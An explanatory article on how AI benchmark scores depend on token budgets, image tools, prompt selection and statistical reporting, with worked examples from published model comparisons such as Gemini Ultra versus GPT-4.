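McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether the usual limits hide what models can do. They ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. Every model had the same harness, which summarised older context when it grew long and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. The model received feedback in only one condition, where it was told whether each submission was correct or what partial score it had earned. A run ended early if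 the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

The table shows the average gain, across both conditions, from raising the usual budget to the study's level. Where published limits vary, the highest is the baseline.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
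| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software tests had little left to gain from a larger budget, partly because testers already allow millions of tokens. That reason does not apply to HealthBench, where the score hardly changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a long simulated attack, three of five were still improving at 100 million.

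The token limit matters more for some models than for others. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller token budgets than most of their successors. A tight limit can therefore make a newer model look closer in ability to an older one than it is.

These gains come from the scoring rule and feedback as well as from longer thinking. A run counted as solved if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the solve rates on most benchmarks. Feedback also helped the models search. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. McFadyen and colleagues had to remove that benchmark's multiple-choice questions, because a model that learns whether each submission is correct can try every option, such as all ten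 letters on a ten-option MMMU-Pro question.

The same number of tokens can also go into one long run or several short ones. Splitting the tokens among ten runs, and counting a question as solved if any run succeeded, raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

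The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to about one and a half problems per model. The study also used only one, deliberately simple harness, and models might gain more from the same budget with a better one. Most importantly, its tasks are mostly text, and none of the seven benchmarks mainly tests vision. A model answering one MMMU-Pro question in a single reply will usually stop long before it reaches a million tokens. More computation seems likelier to help with an image if the model has tools that let it look at the image again.

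### Scores with and without image tools

With a cropping tool, the model selects a rectangle in the image, and the harness returns an enlarged copy of that part as a new image. With a code tool, the model can also write programs that sharpen the image, measure distances in pixels or count areas of one colour.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 at max effort with and without a cropping tool for the model's system card in February 2026. Two months later, for the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic tested it again under different conditions. FigQA asks about figures from biology papers, and CharXiv Reasoning asks about charts from scientific papers. All scores are averages over five runs, in percent:

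| Benchmark | February, no tools | February, cropping tool | April, no tools | April, cropping and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA | 58.0 | 78.3 | 58.5 | 75.1 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 68.5 | 77.4 | 61.5 | 78.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | 73.9 | 77.3 | not given | not given |

The cropping tool added 20.3 points on FigQA but only 3.4 on MMMU-Pro. One likely reason is that scientific figures contain small labels and several panels, while many exam questions have simple images and demand more knowledge. The tool also widened Opus 4.6's lead over Opus 4.5 on FigQA from 1.4 points to 8.9. Human experts score 77% on this test, which Opus 4.6 surpassed in February only with the tool.

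#### The April re-run

The Mythos Preview card confirms that Anthropic added the code tools, replaced the model that graded FigQA and CharXiv answers, and began leaving the tested model's reasoning in the text that the grader reads. The old grader sometimes lowered scores by producing malformed verdicts, especially after long tool use. Anthropic re-ran the older models with the new tools and grader to keep the comparison fair.

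Opus 4.6 lost seven points on CharXiv without tools, even though the model and effort level were the same and the new tools weren't used. Anthropic reports that leaving the reasoning in noticeably lowered this model's CharXiv score but had a negligible effect everywhere else. The measured gain from tools on CharXiv almost doubled, from 8.9 points to 17.4, mostly because the score without tools was lower.

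Mythos Preview's 86.1% is 17.6 points above the old score of 68.5%, but its like-for-like lead, measured against the re-run, is 24.6 points. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro because many of its images were in the training data and the company could not easily estimate the effect.

Tools reversed the ranking of two models on ScreenSpot-Pro, which asks a model to locate buttons and other small targets in screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.0% without tools, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 57.7%, but with tools it scored 82.4%, slightly behind Opus 4.6 at 83.1%.

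#### Newer models

The cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, from July and September 2026, use harder tests. Chartography covers 100 specialised types of chart. In BenchCAD, the model sees a mechanical part from several sides and writes code that reproduces it. The score is the volume that the two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together, so 1 is a perfect copy. GDP.pdf asks about long professional documents and measures the share of marking criteria that a reply meets. Each cell in the table gives the score without tools and then with cropping and code tools, as Anthropic reports for the first three models and Anthropic for the last:

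| Model | Chartography | BenchCAD | GDP.pdf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% → 75.0% | 0.277 → 0.521 | 77.5% → 84.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.0% → 85.2% | 0.378 → 0.678 | 81.8% → 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% → 83.0% | 0.366 → 0.821 | 83.4% → 85.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% → 86.2% | 0.437 → 0.843 | 85.4% → 85.1% |

Tools more than doubled every score on Chartography but did not raise Fable 5.1's score on GDP.pdf. They also reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on two of the three tests, putting Opus 5 ahead on BenchCAD and Mythos 5 ahead on GDP.pdf. No single correction could therefore convert between scores with and without tools.

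Some of the scores also depended on fixes to the tests. Anthropic found that BenchCAD's original prompt mislabelled the positions of all four cameras, and that its own harness had unnecessarily truncated long GDP.pdf documents. Fixing the truncation raised scores significantly, and Anthropic re-ran its earlier models.

### Does a cropping tool test vision?

A score with a cropping tool measures both vision and tool use. If the harness shrinks a large screenshot to fit the model's input, a small button may become a blur. The targets in ScreenSpot-Pro cover less than 0.1% of the screen on average. An enlarged crop from the original file restores the lost detail, much as a magnifying glass helps a person read a map, and few people would call that cheating. The model must still choose the right place to look and then recognise what is there.

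Code tools can also make precise measurements for the model. In the profit-margin question, a program could find the top edge of each bar, convert its height from pixels into millions and calculate the margins. The model would still have to tell the revenue bars from the cost bars and read the scale. In BenchCAD, a model with tools can draw its own part and compare it with the original, so part of the gain comes from checking and correcting its work.

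Anthropic's cost curves for Chartography and BenchCAD show that Opus 5 scored significantly higher with tools and thinking than with thinking alone, at the same or lower cost. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that tools help because the model spends more tokens. The tools must therefore provide something that more thinking about the original image does not.

To find out what the tools contribute, a tester could run the same questions in four settings: without tools, with the relevant region already enlarged by a person, with a cropping tool, and with both cropping and code. If the prepared enlargement helps as much as the cropping tool, the model can find the region and lacked only the detail. If the enlargement helps much more, the model has trouble deciding where to look. Any further gain from code would reflect measurement, calculation or checking. The system cards compare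 the no-tools setting only with cropping and code together or with a cropping tool alone, so their results cannot separate these abilities.

A company whose app sends the model a photograph and waits for one reply needs the score without tools. If the app gives the model a workspace with tools similar to those in the test, the score with tools is closer to the performance the company will get.

The harness can also remove the visual part of a task by giving the model text instead of images. The OfficeQA Pro benchmark consists of questions about old United States Treasury documents. Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with added safeguards, scored 57.9% when Databricks, the company behind the benchmark, supplied them as images. The harnesses may also have differed in other ways.

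## Trying several settings and reporting the result

Four prompts, five effort levels and the option of using tools make forty settings for one model. If a tester runs them all and reports the highest score, that score will usually overstate how well the model would do on new questions in the same setting.

### Why the best score is too high

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those that someone could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measures the resulting uncertainty with the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy over all such questions. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, it is

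standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

A score of 60% on the 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,730), or about 1.2 percentage points.

Suppose a tester tries 61 prompts, as many as Ismithdeen and colleagues wrote, and all of them have a true accuracy of 60%. One prompt will then score highest only by chance. The highest of 61 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt would score about 62.7%.

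In practice the errors are correlated, because every prompt is tested on the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all 61 scores without favouring any prompt. If the results of any two prompts have a correlation *r* across questions, the part of the error specific to each prompt has a standard deviation of √(1 − r) times the standard error. With r = 0.6, the expected excess falls from 2.7 points to 1.7.

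It falls further if some prompts really are better, because the winner then partly deserves its place. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × s × κ,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum in standard deviations (2.3 for 61 candidates).

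| Assumption about the 61 prompts | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| Equally good, independent errors | 2.7 points |
| Equally good, same questions (r = 0.6) | 1.7 points |
| Same questions, measured scores with a standard deviation of 2 points | 0.6 points |

MMMU-Pro publishes the higher of two scores, which introduces the same bias, but the bias is only about 0.4 points if the two settings are equally good and r = 0.6.

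#### Measurements of the bias

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the bias in their own program, Orcetra, which tries dozens of statistical models on a table of data. Orcetra had reported the best score any of these models got on the test data, which raised its reported accuracy by 0.27 points. The increase was about a fifth of the upper bound they had calculated, because the models were all scored on the same test data. Even a bias this small can change which program ranks first when scores are close. On 104 datasets, choosing by test score raised the share on which Orcetra beat both of its rivals from 32.7% to 37.5%.

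Unequal running times distorted the comparison more. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds, Orcetra typically ran for 120 seconds, while its rivals ran for 62 and 70. When Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3% on the datasets they re-ran, and its lead was no longer statistically significant.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied automatic prompt search for eleven open-weight models on text-only mathematics and law questions. (They are not the team behind the harness experiment.) They compared two ways of reporting the best prompt with a common reference score. One chose and scored the prompt on the same questions. The other chose it on half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged over ten random splits. The table gives the average excess over the reference in points, and the last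 column is calculated from the other two:

| Subject and search method | Same questions | Separate questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

The first column overstates the selection bias. The reference is a weighted average over all the candidate prompts, in which a prompt that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight. Much of the excess therefore arises because the best prompt is better than the average one. The last column more closely estimates the harm from reusing questions, but it is probably somewhat too high, because choosing a prompt using only half the questions also makes the choice slightly worse.

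### A procedure that avoids the bias

The remedy is to choose on one set of questions and score on another:

1. Before running anything, write down the candidate settings, the number of trials each model will get, and the comparisons that matter.
2. Divide the questions into a development set and a test set, and keep questions about the same image together.
3. Run the candidates on the development set, repair any marking errors, and choose a setting for each model.
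4. Run the chosen settings once on the test set.
5. Publish the scores of every setting, including the rejected ones, and any departure from the plan.

Reserving 500 of the 1,730 questions for development leaves 1,230 for the test and raises the standard error from 1.2 points to 1.4. With only 500 development questions, the tester also cannot reliably distinguish prompts that differ by a point or two, and so may miss the best one. The reported score is still an unbiased estimate for the chosen prompt. Repeated random splits use the questions more fully, but different splits can select different prompts, so the average score describes the whole procedure of choosing and testing a prompt.

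A tester who compares two settings fixed in advance and reports both scores needs no development set, because nothing is being selected.

#### Automatic tuning on a standard leaderboard

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) applied much of this procedure to HELM, a public leaderboard for language models. They tested six models on seven text-only benchmarks with HELM's usual prompt, a near-copy of it, a CoT prompt, and two automatic optimisers. The optimisers tried 13 to 16 combinations of instructions or worked examples for each model, with up to three examples in a prompt. They drew the examples from training questions, compared the combinations on separate validation questions, and did not use the test set.

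With each model's best method, accuracy rose by about 6 points on average, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The final choice among methods used test scores, which adds some selection bias to these figures, but the bias cannot be large because the CoT prompt alone raised the average from 60.5% to 66.2%. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with HELM's prompt and trailed it by 3.5 with the CoT prompt, so this reversal doesn't depend on picking the best score for each model.

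The optimisers added almost nothing to CoT, reaching 66.3% on average. Aali and colleagues take this as a sign that CoT makes models less sensitive to prompt design. Small validation sets may also explain the result. The one for MMLU-Pro had 35 questions, which gives a standard error of about 8 points. One optimiser selected a prompt that scored 56.5% on the test with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 68.5% for plain CoT.

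### Comparing two settings question by question

Suppose a model answers all 1,730 questions once directly and once with CoT prompting:

| | Right directly | Wrong directly |
|---|---|---|
| Right with CoT | 888 | 190 |
| Wrong with CoT | 150 | 502 |

These invented results give 60.0% for direct answers and 62.3% for CoT, a gain of 40 questions or 2.3 points. The 1,390 questions with the same outcome in both settings contribute nothing to this gain. If *b* questions are right only with CoT and *c* only with direct answers, the standard error of the gain is

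√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(190 + 150 − 40²/1,730) / 1,730 ≈ 1.1 points.

The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.2 to 4.4 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a standard error of √(1.18² + 1.17²) ≈ 1.7 points and an interval from −0.9 to 5.6. That interval includes zero, so the gain could then be noise. Pairing narrows the interval because the two settings mostly succeed on the same questions (here r is 0.59).

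The standard significance test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the counts of 190 and 150. If neither setting were better, it gives about a 3% chance of a split at least this uneven. Readers cannot work out these counts from the two accuracies, so the tester has to publish them.

#### Shared images and repeated answers

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If five questions concern one chart and the model misreads it, it may get all five wrong. Miller corrects for this by treating each group of related questions as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. Image benchmarks with several questions per picture need the same correction.

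CoT replies also vary from run to run. If the tester asks each question several times, the question's score is the average over its answers, because five answers to each of 1,730 questions do not amount to 8,650 independent questions. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that asking twice reduces the variance of the accuracy by a third and asking four times by half, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers is a poor substitute for repeats because it changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

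#### Many comparisons

Comparing every pair of five settings takes ten tests, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. With the usual 5% threshold for each pair, 19% of the simulations produced at least one "significant" difference. The *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowered this to 4%. Among six real models tested on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

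The same arithmetic applies to comparing settings. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's method, a less strict version of Bonferroni's correction for multiple comparisons, to every pair of models, so users cannot correct only for the pairs they decide to report.

### Does CoT help one model more than another?

A common mistake is to test each model's gain separately and compare the verdicts. Suppose model A has the results above, while model B gets 165 questions right only with CoT and 145 only with direct answers:

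| | Gain from CoT | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.3 points | 1.1 | 0.2 to 4.4 |
| Model B | 1.2 points | 1.0 | −0.8 to 3.1 |
| A's gain minus B's | 1.2 points | 1.5 | −1.7 to 4.0 |

A's gain is significant and B's is not, but the difference between them could easily be chance. The last row shows the test of this difference, the interaction. For each question, the tester subtracts B's change from A's, then calculates the mean and standard error of the results. The table assumes that the two models' changes are unrelated, but if CoT tends to help both models on the same questions, the standard error is smaller. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the two gains must differ by about 3 points to be significantly different. Detecting an interaction therefore takes more questions than detecting an ordinary gain of the same size.

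With more models and settings, a single regression can test all the effects together. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three harnesses on 139 general-assistant tasks, with three attempts at each. Its regression predicts the odds of success from the task, its difficulty level, the model and the harness. A second version that also lets the effect of the harness differ between models fitted the data significantly better (p < 0.0001).

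Starace registered the predictions in advance, including one that more capable models would depend less on the harness. That prediction failed for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. The difference between its best and worst harness was 28 points when attempts affected by a software fault were left out, and 14 points when they were counted as wrong answers. One harness also had different tools from the other two, contrary to the plan. Starace discloses both problems, so readers can see that the interaction is well supported but its size is uncertain.

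The choice of scale can also change which model appears to gain more. If one model rises from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 95%, the first gains more percentage points, but its odds of success are multiplied by 1.5 and the second model's by 2.1. A regression on odds can therefore show a larger gain for the second model. The tester should state in advance which scale the comparison will use.

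### PromptEval: many prompts from a few runs

Calculating a model's average accuracy across prompts, or the range of accuracy a user might see, requires results from many prompts. Running 100 prompts on 1,730 questions would take 173,000 replies. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the results from a small fraction of those replies.

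The method treats the results as a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each question. It runs a random selection of cells, spread so that every prompt and every question gets about the same number. It then fits a model from educational testing, the *Rasch model*:

P(prompt i gets question j right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the strength of the prompt and βⱼ the difficulty of the question. A prompt that scored badly on hard questions may turn out to be stronger than one that scored well on easy questions. The fitted probabilities fill the empty cells, and each prompt's estimated accuracy is the average of its row. More elaborate versions also use the prompt's wording or punctuation to predict its strength.

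With a budget of two full runs, the tester would have 3,460 replies, or about 35 per prompt. An average of 35 replies has a standard error of about 8 points, so the raw scores would exaggerate the differences between prompts. PromptEval reduces this noise by combining information across the grid. On MMLU, it accurately estimated how accuracy was distributed over 100 prompts with a budget of two full runs. The median takes the fewest replies to estimate, while extremes such as the lowest-scoring 5% of prompts take more.

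Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 prompts in full on 15 open models. Within a single subject, scores with the best and worst prompts typically differed by about 10 points. When scores were averaged over MMLU's 57 subjects, the differences were small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every prompt. The prompts that worked best varied from model to model, so a prompt tuned on one model may not work well on another.

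The basic model assumes that if one prompt is better than another, it is better on every question. This is reasonable for rewordings of one instruction but not for a mixture of direct and CoT prompts, since CoT can help with calculations and harm spatial judgements. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends treating direct and CoT prompting as separate conditions instead of averaging over them like variations in wording. A tester could run PromptEval separately for each condition. If the tester uses PromptEval to pick the best prompt, that prompt still needs a fresh test.

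### More questions or more settings?

A limited budget can pay for more questions or more settings. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out which helps more on leaderboards for agents. They analysed about 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks and separated the variation due to the model, the task, the harness and their interactions. *Reliability* here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models, from 0 to 1:

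reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/T + V(model × harness)/H + V(rest)/(T × H)],

where V stands for variance, T is the number of tasks and H the number of harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by T but leaves the model-by-harness term untouched.

Across the nine benchmarks of one leaderboard, the reliability of rankings ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. Most of these benchmarks had only two harnesses, so the estimates for single benchmarks are rough.

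The formula also applies to prompts if H is the number of prompts. Suppose models' true averages over prompts have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each prompt raises some models' scores and lowers others' by about 2 points. With unlimited questions, reliability is 9 / (9 + 4) = 0.69 for one prompt and 9 / (9 + 4/4) = 0.90 for four.

The effect sizes found for harnesses do not carry over to prompts, because a harness affects every step of a long task. The evidence on prompts is mixed. Messing found that prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the uncertainty in MMLU accuracy, and four wordings gave scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (*Brittlebench*, 2026) attribute up to half of the variance in a model's performance to prompt changes that leave the right answer the same, and report that a single such change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

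These percentages measure different things. Messing divides up the uncertainty in the overall score, where many reversals on individual questions cancel out, while Romanou and colleagues divide up the right and wrong answers themselves. Romanou and colleagues also include typos and split words among their prompt changes, and because they ran each prompt only once, they could not separate its effect from random variation. Both studies used text-only questions. Someone testing multimodal models can run a small pilot with a few models and prompts to see whether the model-by-prompt term is large enough to justify more prompts.

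### What a report must state

For another team to repeat a comparison, the report needs:

- the exact version of each model, with its reasoning mode, effort level and temperature
- the full prompts, including any examples and their order, and the image resolution, tools, harness and token limits
- the version and number of questions, any exclusions, and which questions served for development and which for the test
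- the rule for extracting and marking answers, with the number of unreadable replies in each setting
- every setting tried, its score, and the number of trials and amount of computation each model received
- the number of attempts per question and how they were combined
- the standard error of each score, and for each pair of settings the number of questions right in only one of them
- the comparisons planned in advance, the correction for multiple comparisons, and any departures from the plan
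- the reply and mark for every question, so that others can run tests the first team did not think of

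## Checking a published comparison

Most published score tables leave out much of what another team would need to repeat the test. Readers can still recover a good deal of it from column headings, footnotes and other testers' results for the same models.

### What to look for

For each score that matters, these are the things to find out:

1. *Who ran the model?* Developers usually test their own model and copy rivals' scores from the rivals' announcements. The scores then come from different prompts and marking rules.
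2. *Which model was it, exactly?* One name can cover several versions released months apart.
3. *What was the setting?* This includes examples, reasoning mode, effort, tools and harness. A column heading may not apply to every row.
4. *How many attempts did the model get?* The label "pass@1" means one attempt. "Maj1@32" means that the model wrote 32 replies and the most common answer counted.
5. *Which version of the test was it?* MMMU-Pro alone has three, and their scores differ by many points.
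6. *Did the rivals have the same chance?* If the settings differ, the reader should look for a matching pair of scores, either lower in the table or on a public leaderboard.
7. *Is the lead larger than chance would produce?* Few tables give standard errors, but anyone can estimate one from the accuracy and the number of questions.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 in December 2023

Google introduced Gemini Ultra, then its most capable model, in the technical report *Gemini* (2023). The main result was 90.04% on the text-only exam MMLU. The text compares this with the previous best, GPT-4's 86.4%.

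The two scores come from different settings. OpenAI had obtained the 86.4% with five examples in the prompt. Google obtained the 90.04% from 32 rationales per question, which it combined by a rule:

1. The model writes 32 rationales, each with an answer.
2. If enough of them agree on one answer, that answer counts.
3. If not, the rule ignores the rationales and uses the answer the model finds most probable without CoT.

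Google set the threshold for "enough" on separate validation questions. Suppose it is 20 of the 32 rationales. If 25 rationales end in C, the answer is C. If 14 end in C and 12 in B, neither reaches 20, so the direct answer is used instead, even if it is A. The rule makes sense because disagreement among the rationales is a sign that the reasoning is unreliable. But the 14,042 test questions require about 450,000 rationales, which takes a lot of computation.

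The table in the *Gemini* report also includes the scores needed for a fair comparison, because Google itself ran GPT-4 with 32 rationales through OpenAI's API.

| Setting | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 rationales for both | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini by 2.75 points |
| Five examples for both | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| 32 rationales for Gemini, five examples for GPT-4 | 90.04% | 86.4% | Gemini by 3.64 points |

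With this many questions, the standard error of each score is about 0.3 points, so neither model's lead under matched settings is likely to be due to chance. Gemini gained 6.3 points from the more elaborate setting and GPT-4 gained only 0.9, although GPT-4's two scores come from different testers and perhaps different versions of the model. Gemini was better with 32 rationales per question, and GPT-4 was better with an ordinary five-shot prompt.

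Google also announced that Ultra was the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU, which "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates at 89.8%. That claim is weaker than the one about GPT-4, because Ultra leads the experts by 0.24 points, about one standard error, and scores 6 points below them when prompted with five examples.

#### The image tests in the same report

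The number of replies also matters in Google's claim that Ultra beat the previous best score on MMMU by more than 5 points. Ultra scored 62.4% by majority vote over 32 replies, while GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 56.8% with one. With one reply each, Ultra scored 59.4% and led by 2.6 points. Google counted Ultra ahead in five of the six disciplines, but with one reply each it was ahead in four. It lost its lead in business, where it scored 62.7% with the vote and 56.7% with one reply, compared with GPT-4V's 59.3%.

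On ChartQA, the rival model, GPT-4V, had the more elaborate setting. It scored 78.5% with four examples and CoT, while Ultra scored 80.8% with no examples and an instruction to give short answers. The extra help may not have helped GPT-4V, since later tests found that CoT lowered two small models' scores on ChartQA.

#### The Carnegie Mellon re-test

Later that month Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, checked some of Google's results from outside. Most of the team worked at Carnegie Mellon University. Ultra was not yet public, so they tested the next largest model, Gemini Pro, and gave every model the same prompts. They also asked the Gemini team for advice, but adopted a recommended prompt only if it worked better for all the models. The table compares their MMLU scores with Google's:

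| Tester and setting | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, eight rationales | 79.13% | not given |
| Google's table, five examples | 71.8% | 70% |
| Akter and colleagues, five examples | 65.22% | 67.75% |
| Akter and colleagues, five examples with CoT | 62.09% | 70.07% |

With five examples, Gemini Pro went from leading by 1.8 points to trailing by 2.5. Akter and colleagues attribute their lower scores to prompt sensitivity and accept that other prompts might do better. They also took only one rationale per question because sampling several would have cost too much. Using a single rationale helps explain the gap from 79.13%, but not the 6.6-point difference between the two five-example scores.

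The researchers found that Gemini Pro chose option D far more often than the other models did, perhaps because Google had trained it less on multiple-choice questions. With its safety filters on, Gemini Pro replied to only 28% of the questions on human sexuality and 85% of those on moral scenarios. The researchers switched the filters off for the scores in the table, so the filters cannot explain those scores.

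The scoring method may also have contributed. When the prompt included five examples, the researchers took the first character of the reply as the answer, so a reply that began with other words counted as wrong. Google may also have tested a version of the model that outsiders could not use. Its table labels a few scores, such as those for programming, as coming from the further-trained version behind its API, but the MMLU scores have no such label.

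The re-test is good evidence of what an outside user could expect from Gemini Pro with standard prompts, but it does not prove that Google's figure was wrong. Google had not released the model's replies or the full details of its tests, so nobody outside the company could determine why the two results differed.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the headings of columns

Google's tables from 2025 show single and multiple attempts in separate rows, which removes the problem with the MMMU claim of 2023. The settings are harder to follow. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, takes rivals' scores from their developers, or from public leaderboards where the developers gave none. Google DeepMind did the same in a June table with newer models. The single-attempt MMMU scores include these:

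| Model | Column heading | MMMU | Setting given in the footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (May) | 64K Extended Thinking | 75.0% | 64,000 tokens of thinking |
| GPT-4.1 (May) | no setting | 75.0% | none |
| Claude Opus 4 (June) | 32k thinking | 76.5% | unclear |
| OpenAI o3 (June) | High | 82.9% | not a high-effort result |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | Thinking | 82.0% | default sampling |

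The heading over the Claude 3.7 Sonnet column gives the setting used for MMMU, but many other scores in the column came from different settings. Claude had 32,000 tokens of thinking on a code-editing test, 16,000 on Humanity's Last Exam and none on several other tests. Someone who reads down the column to find Claude's strengths and weaknesses is therefore comparing scores from four settings.

In June, o3's scores appeared under the heading "High", but a footnote excluded MMMU and four other tests from the high-effort results. For Claude Opus 4, the footnote listed three tests scored in reasoning mode, and MMMU was not one of them. Either the heading or the list must be incomplete, and a reader would have to check Anthropic's announcement to find out which.

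This row still gives no reason to rank Gemini first, because Google reports that o3 scored 0.9 points more without a high-effort run. The tie at 75.0% did not occur under equal conditions, because one model had a large allowance for thinking and OpenAI did not train the other as a reasoning model.

The table doesn't show that o3 would have scored higher at high effort, since more effort sometimes lowers a score. It also doesn't show how GPT-4.1 would compare with Claude 3.7 Sonnet if Claude's thinking were off. A lead of 0.9 points is too small to support any ranking when the scores come from two developers who may have used different prompts and marking rules.

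The Gemini versions alone differ by more than that. Google gives 81.7% for the March version, 79.6% for the May version and 82.0% for the June version. Google first called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", then renamed it "Experimental" and gave the old name to the May model, so an article that quotes a score for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" could mean either. Google revised the card again, most recently on June 27, 2025, according to Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*. A table's date is therefore worth noting along with its numbers.

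### Gemini 4 Argon and the tables of late 2026

Google DeepMind published a table comparing its Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The column headings give the models' names but not their effort levels. Google has recently kept such details elsewhere. For example, its August model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), refers readers to a separate page on methods.

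For the row on Chartography, the test of specialised charts, the benchmark's maker supplies the missing settings. Surge AI's *Chartography* page has a public leaderboard:

| Model | Google's table | Surge AI's leaderboard | Effort label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5% | not listed | not listed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 71.6% | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 71% | Max |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3% | 66.3% | Adaptive/Max |
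| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2% | 46.2% | Adaptive/Max |

Four scores match Surge AI's exactly, so Google most likely took them from there. If so, one outside tester ran all four models, which is reassuring. Carbon's score has no such confirmation. Surge AI also plots the scores against cost and tokens, so readers can match the models on either measure instead of by effort label.

Neither table mentions tools, which make a large difference on this test. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scores 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with cropping and code. Surge AI's score for the model, 46.2%, is close to the no-tools result. Its scores for two older models, 27.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.9% for Opus 4.8, are within about 2 points of Anthropic's no-tools results. Surge AI almost certainly ran the models without image tools.

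Argon leads Fable 5.1 by 25 points at reading charts without tools. With tools, Fable scores higher than any result in Google's row, but a fair comparison would need Argon's score with tools too. Argon's 0.6-point lead over Astra is too small to interpret without a standard error.

#### The same test under another version number

OpenAI had published its own table for GPT-6 Astra, and some of the same tests appear in both. One is the Intelligence Index, in which the testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks:

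| Test | Model | OpenAI's table | Google's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 (version 4.1.1) | 57 (version 5.0) |
| Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 (version 4.1.1) | 49 (version 5.0) |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% (no version given) | 73.1% (version 1.1) |

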